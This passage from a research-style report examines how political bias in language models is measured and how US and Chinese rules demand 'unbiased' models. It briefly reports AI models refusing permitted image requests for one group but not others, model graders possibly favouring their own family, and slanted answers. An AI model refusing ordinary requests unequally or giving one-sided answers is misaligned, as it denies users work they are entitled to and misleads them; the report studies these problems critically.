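Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Opus 4.1 did better than Llama 4 on all three properties, so it ranks higher however a buyer weights them. Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 are harder to rank because they were about level on even-handedness, and Grok refused less often but Opus mentioned the other side more.

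Treating the inclusion of opposing perspectives as a merit is itself a value judgment, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want one with reservations. Requiring equally strong evidence on both sides is a problem when eight studies support one side and two support the other. Anthropic also gave all topics equal weight, though voters care about some far more than others.

Claude was tested with its public system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so part of Claude's advantage over GPT-5 may come from the prompt. Gemini, however, got the highest score without a system prompt.

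A Claude model grading other Claude models may also favour them. As a check, Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. That judgment might be right if neutrality means declining to take sides, but not if it means helping both sides equally.

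Models that agree with each other can share a bias. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. These results are a reason to have people check a sample of any model judge's political labels. They do not show that Anthropic's scores are wrong, because placing an article on a political scale is a different task from comparing two answers.

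In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports a newer run of the same test with a Claude grader. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness, so this score no longer separates the company's recent models. They differed more in acknowledging the other side, which Sonnet 5 did almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also refused least often, in 4.7% of cases. The test again included the public system prompt. Businesses that build on the model can leave that prompt out, so Anthropic encourages them to use the same or similar wording.

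### Slant as users see it

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models in pairs and judge their partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the respondents made 180,126 evaluations on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

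This method comes closest to measuring neutrality as acceptance by both sides. It avoids the problems of model judges, and the result is hard to dismiss as Republican hostility because many Democrats saw the same slant. But perceived slant depends on the raters' own politics. If the American public moved to the right, the same answers would seem further left. An accurate answer can also seem slanted to people who are wrong about the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this explains little of their result, because they chose topics that mainly involve trade-offs between values.

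In the same study, when prompted to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence, and people, especially Republicans, saw less of a leftward slant. A developer could therefore improve its score on this measure by making answers vaguer, even though vaguer answers would help only some users.

### The *Washington Post*'s test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test based on the work of the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság describes the method in *Nagy chatbot-teszt*. Journalists asked the models more than two dozen political questions, with personalisation switched off, and requested 30-word answers. They recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

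The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and presented a right-leaning position just once. Its answers supported, for example, higher taxes on top incomes and overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that lets companies and unions spend freely on political campaigns. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot from the conservative platform Gab.

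These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%. The newspaper tested a later model and asked only about contested politics, whereas OpenAI's estimate covers every kind of conversation. The 30-word limit also leaves little room for qualifications, so a model that would normally present both sides might drop one. But Gemini included both sides within the same limit, so the limit cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's result.

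Scoring answers higher for mentioning both sides is also a value judgment. Világgazdaság reports that most of the other models gave no argument for taking territory by military force, while Gemini presented both sides even on such subjects, which counts as more balanced under the newspaper's method. Many people would not count an argument for conquest among the reasonable views, and a developer who agreed would have to accept a worse score.

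### Do the tests agree?

Google's models did best, ahead of OpenAI's, in Anthropic's test, the survey of users and the newspaper's test. The tests cover different versions of the models and use different judges (a language model, the public and journalists), so their agreement is better evidence than any single score. It supports the view that an imperfect standard can still be used to rank some models.

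Grok's results varied between tests. Anthropic scored Grok 4 as highly even-handed, while the newspaper found that a later version leaned left more often than not. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a third test, by Forum AI, in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. Changes between versions may explain part of the variation. The tests also measured different things, so a model could write equally good essays for both sides, give left-leaning arguments in a short answer about tax and still favour the right when discussing the news.

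Forum AI asked the four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and also checked the facts in their answers. Almost 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. The other outside tests and the companies' two bias scores would not detect these errors, because an answer can present both sides fairly and still get the date of the election wrong. Forum AI's best-known result, that 90% of answers about elections failed, is less useful. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so the figure does not show how many answers were biased.

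All of these tests are mainly American. OpenAI says that early results suggest its five faults appear in other regions too, but those results do not settle what counts as left or right there. A European developer would learn little about voters in its own country from an American score for balance on gun control. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a test that used statements from Danish voting advice questionnaires of 2022 and 2026. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

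### Publishing the slant, or offering a choice of models

If every model reflects someone's values, developers could disclose those values instead of claiming the model has none. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the datasets behind chatbots reflect the values of Western, educated and industrialised societies, according to Világgazdaság. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's measured leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries. The label could also describe the training data and the people who developed and tested the model.

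Anthropic already publishes some of the character traits it rewards in training. One commits Claude to acknowledging "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. People can object if they think this is too conservative or not conservative enough, but they can't learn the side effects of training from a statement of intentions. A company could honestly publish its views on workplace policy without knowing that its fine-tuning examples had shifted the model's answers on criminal justice. A useful label would therefore need test results as well as intentions, and someone would have to choose the tests. Fisher and colleagues also point out that slanted models can influence people who know about the slant, so disclosure has a limited effect on users.

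Developers can also let users adjust the model. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and instructions, and says these controls change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. That boundary is reasonable for a fact such as the number of studies on rent caps, but it is less clear for the choice of which studies to mention, where tone and content are harder to separate.

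Another possibility is a market in which models have openly different politics, as newspapers do. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, who co-wrote the study of perceived slant, considers that such a market could offer people a range of informed political views or could let a few billionaires control what the public reads. A choice of models also gives little protection to people who never compare answers, or whose employer or school chooses for them.

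So far, chatbots offer a narrower political choice than their marketing suggests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. Newer models from conservative social media sites had begun to split the field along political lines, but their performance was uneven. In the *Washington Post*'s test, even the two chatbots with a conservative or "anti-woke" image mostly gave left-leaning arguments.

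## What do governments require of "unbiased" models, and can compliance be checked?

Since 2025, US federal policy has been to buy only "unbiased" language models for government staff and public services. President Trump set this policy in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, so the order covers only models that agencies buy.

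### Two principles and their exceptions

The order sets two standards, which it calls the unbiased AI principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

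Vendors can qualify for that exception through disclosure, for instance by publishing the system prompt or evaluation results. Read literally, it lets a developer build a political judgment into a model if it discloses the judgment, although the model as a whole must still be neutral.

The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) that its order is meant to protect Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order cites three incidents, each a different kind of fault. One model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, which is a factual error. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups, which is unequal treatment that testers can measure with matched requests. A third produced the answer that nobody should "misgender" a person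 even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This answers a moral question, so calling it biased requires a moral judgment.

Trump's executive order also defines DEI to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for PALMS, they criticised an answer about prisons for omitting systemic racism, but including it could count as ideology under the order. A developer may therefore be unable to satisfy both standards.

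### What vendors must disclose

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04. He repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put the principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. They must also ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

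Vought suggests that an agency wanting more assurance ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block, the methods and results of any bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor has added to it, including fine-tuning.

The filters on this list block a finished model's outputs. Vought does not mention the quality filters used to select training data, the balance of political text in the corpus, or the instructions for people who write example answers. His list is only illustrative, so an agency could still ask about them, and a data card might describe some of them.

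Bias tests are also optional. An agency can buy a model without seeing one, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* presents the memo as ordering vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts existing contracts under little scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend them.

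The memo does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration and free open-source models, though agencies should still check those models before use. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Individual departments have since passed the instructions on to their own buyers, as the Department of Energy did in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

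### A clause that lost most of its principles

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many other agencies buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for these contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It issued a second draft in June and the final clause on 28 September. The June column below is based on the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and the last column is based on FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

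| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma"; DEI not named | Ban on encoding ideological judgments removed |
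| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | At any time; it must disclose benchmarks only if it penalises a contractor for bias | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractor's liability for removing the model after termination | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

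GSA's March draft also left out the order's exception for judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. Taken literally, the draft might have covered a partisan speech that an official asked the model to write.

The June draft was the most relevant to the research on training data, because it listed ways a contractor might introduce ideology, including training data selection, fine-tuning, reference documents and system prompts. It was also the strictest, since it required contractors to "ensure" neutrality, so effort alone was not enough.

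The final clause keeps a version of truth-seeking and drops most of the rest. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only when the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* notes that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles, which the clause no longer lists. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulations. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

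By contrast, the Pentagon issued standard contract language built on both principles in October 2026, according to MeriTalk, and told its buyers that compliance with the order and with M-26-04 is mandatory. A contractor that receives written notice of an apparently noncompliant output has 15 business days to respond. If it refuses to take corrective action, the department has contractual grounds to act, because the terms are material to the contract. Officials can adapt the language to the complexity and risk of a purchase. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the military may therefore have contracts that describe its obligations differently.

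### Support and objections

The aim has some support outside the administration. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a leftward slant in nearly all the models in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias". But she objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which people would interpret differently. She fears that officials could call some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company that made the model.

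EFF, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology and one other group had asked GSA in August to remove the principles from the clause because they were "ill-defined", according to EPIC (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less harmful, but still thinks it leaves officials a little room to coerce vendors.

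Procurement lawyers worried that contractors could be penalized for breaking a rule that was not clearly defined. In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts argued that the March draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Some state laws increasingly require companies to test their models for unfair treatment of demographic groups, but the federal government might regard that testing as ideology. M-26-04 also tells agencies to make the requirements material to payment. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) warns that this could expose contractors to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the final clause with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

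Contractors mostly objected that they do not control the models they use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) points out that most contractors use or integrate another company's model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or force the developer to say whether it configured the model to comply with foreign rules. BSA, a software industry association, says that contractors cannot "flow up" duties to developers. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the government and accesses the underlying model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

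This objection is convincing for the underlying model but not for what the contractor adds, because a contractor that fine-tunes a model chooses the examples and can test the result. GSA eased the problem by asking only for reasonable efforts, but contractors can still be responsible for models they do not control, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warned in late October.

### Documents, data or answers

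The order bans "intentionally" encoded judgments, and documents are the best evidence of intent. An inspector who read Grok's July 2025 system prompt would have seen the instruction to assume that some media information is biased. xAI's notes to its data workers about "woke ideology" would have been even more informative, but M-26-04 does not list such notes among the items to request.

Documents are much weaker evidence of a lean that nobody intended. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model on Graham and colleagues' 50 answers about workplace policy and truthfully says so. Neither that description nor an ordinary table of benchmark results would reveal the resulting leftward lean. It is also unclear whether the vendor would have broken the order, since it did not encode the lean intentionally, but the model would arguably no longer be a neutral tool.

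An inspector with access to the training data would find openly partisan answers by reading it. But reading it would not show how ordinary-looking advice changes a model's answers on other subjects, or reveal a trait hidden in number sequences. Even a full count of political documents would not show whether a model complies, because no US rule specifies an acceptable ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

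A large enough test of a model's answers can detect a lean, whatever caused it. Suppose an agency makes a model choose between left-leaning and right-leaning options and treats an even split as neutral. To have an 80% chance of detecting a model that picks the left-leaning option 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 780 separate questions ((1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05²). If the model picks it 60% of the time, about 200 are enough. Asking a few questions hundreds of times each would mostly measure the model's lean on those few questions.

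Such a test would not measure "unsolicited" ideological content, however, because forcing a choice solicits an opinion. To measure that, the agency would have to give the model ordinary work, such as summarising a report on housing, and have someone judge whether the result takes a side nobody asked for. The standard would then depend partly on that person's judgment.

The choice of test also matters, since a model could pass one and fail another, as Grok's varied results suggest. Carvão and colleagues found in May 2026 that models from different vendors interpret the same policies differently. A disagreement between two models therefore does not show which one is slanted, and if an agency used one vendor's model to grade another's, the result would partly depend on the grading model's interpretation.

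One good reason to keep the government's benchmarks secret is that developers cannot train a model to pass questions they have not seen. But secrecy also hides the benchmark's value judgments, and a contractor that fails cannot tell whether the model or the questions are at fault. GSA's June compromise, to reveal the benchmark only when the government uses it against a contractor, keeps most of the benefit of secrecy. Agencies could also publish the scoring rules and a sample of the questions while withholding the rest.

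The Pentagon's procedure begins with apparently noncompliant outputs, but a single output is poor evidence of bias because even a balanced model sometimes gives a one-sided answer. If one answer in 1,000 were slanted and an agency's staff asked 100,000 questions on contested subjects, they would see about 100 slanted answers, some in each direction. To test for bias, a contractor could use its 15 days to repeat the disputed prompt many times and compare the answers with those to a matching prompt from the other side. Because 15 days is enough time to rewrite a system prompt but hardly enough to retrain a large model and check the result, the deadline may encourage contractors to fix the prompt and leave the bias in the weights.

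Factual errors are easier to establish. An inspector can check what a model says about the Founding Fathers against historical records, which is a point in favour of GSA's decision to keep the accuracy requirement. Answers that depend on disputed evidence, such as the effect of rent caps, are harder to check.

### After an agency or reseller fine-tunes the model

A vendor's test result applies only to the version the vendor tested. Fine-tuning on even ordinary workplace answers can shift a model's lean, so an agency that buys a model with a good score and fine-tunes it on its own personnel guidance cannot assume that the score still holds. The shift might be small, but the agency would have to retest the model to find out.

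The rules only partly address bias introduced by fine-tuning. Vought applies M-26-04 to any procured model, however an agency deploys or "further modifies" it, and lets agencies ask resellers about their fine-tuning. He expects documents on training and evaluation for models that an agency develops itself. But he does not require anyone to repeat a bias test after fine-tuning, or say who is responsible if an agency's own training biases a vendor's compliant model. A vendor could reasonably refuse to pay for removing a model if the bias came from the agency's training examples.

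GSA's March draft had the better target for testing, which was the system "as deployed and configured for government users". It also required contractors to report any change that materially increased bias, within seven days of identifying the change. According to MeriTalk, the final clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. A contractor that never retests its model is unlikely to gain that knowledge.

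A workable rule would require anyone who fine-tunes a model to test the original and the new version on the same questions, including some about subjects far from the training examples. A copy fine-tuned on balanced answers would serve as a control. These tests may cost a small reseller more than the fine-tuning, so agencies might require them only for models that advise the public or deal with contested subjects. Vought already notes that neutrality matters less in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

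### When the state names the values

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They bar providers from generating content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. They also require providers to prevent discrimination, including when selecting training data.

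Compliance is easier to test when a government states the values it requires, though that doesn't make the values any better. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, providers had to have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from their training data, and at least 96% had to pass. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample they should answer. The stock statements that Naseh and colleagues got from DeepSeek's R1 show how a model can respond when its developer has to satisfy such rules.

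Even this standard could miss a small fine-tuning set. Chen and colleagues shifted Llama-2-7B by mixing about 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 ordinary ones. A random sample of 4,000 from that mixture would contain about 75 slanted answers, and the standard allowed 160 failures. The data would pass even if the inspectors recognised every slanted answer. (The Chinese inspectors look for content that the state prohibits, not for a lean between American parties, but the arithmetic is the same.)

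Both governments make value judgments about what a model may write, and both leave much of the testing to the companies. Officials in both countries also have some freedom to interpret broad phrases, such as "core socialist values" in China and "unsolicited ideological content" in the United States. The most important difference is who has to comply. The Chinese rules bind every provider that offers such a service to the public in mainland China, while an American developer can turn down a federal contract and sell the same model to everyone else. Developers have less freedom to do this if they depend on government business, or if they build a single version of a model to suit their largest customer.

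The governments also describe their demands differently. China specifies the values a model must support. The United States asks for a model without ideology, but its order's definition of DEI singles out one set of ideas as the main offender, with no comparable list from the right. OMB and then GSA removed DEI from the text, which made the wording more even-handed but left vendors with less guidance on what an official would object to.
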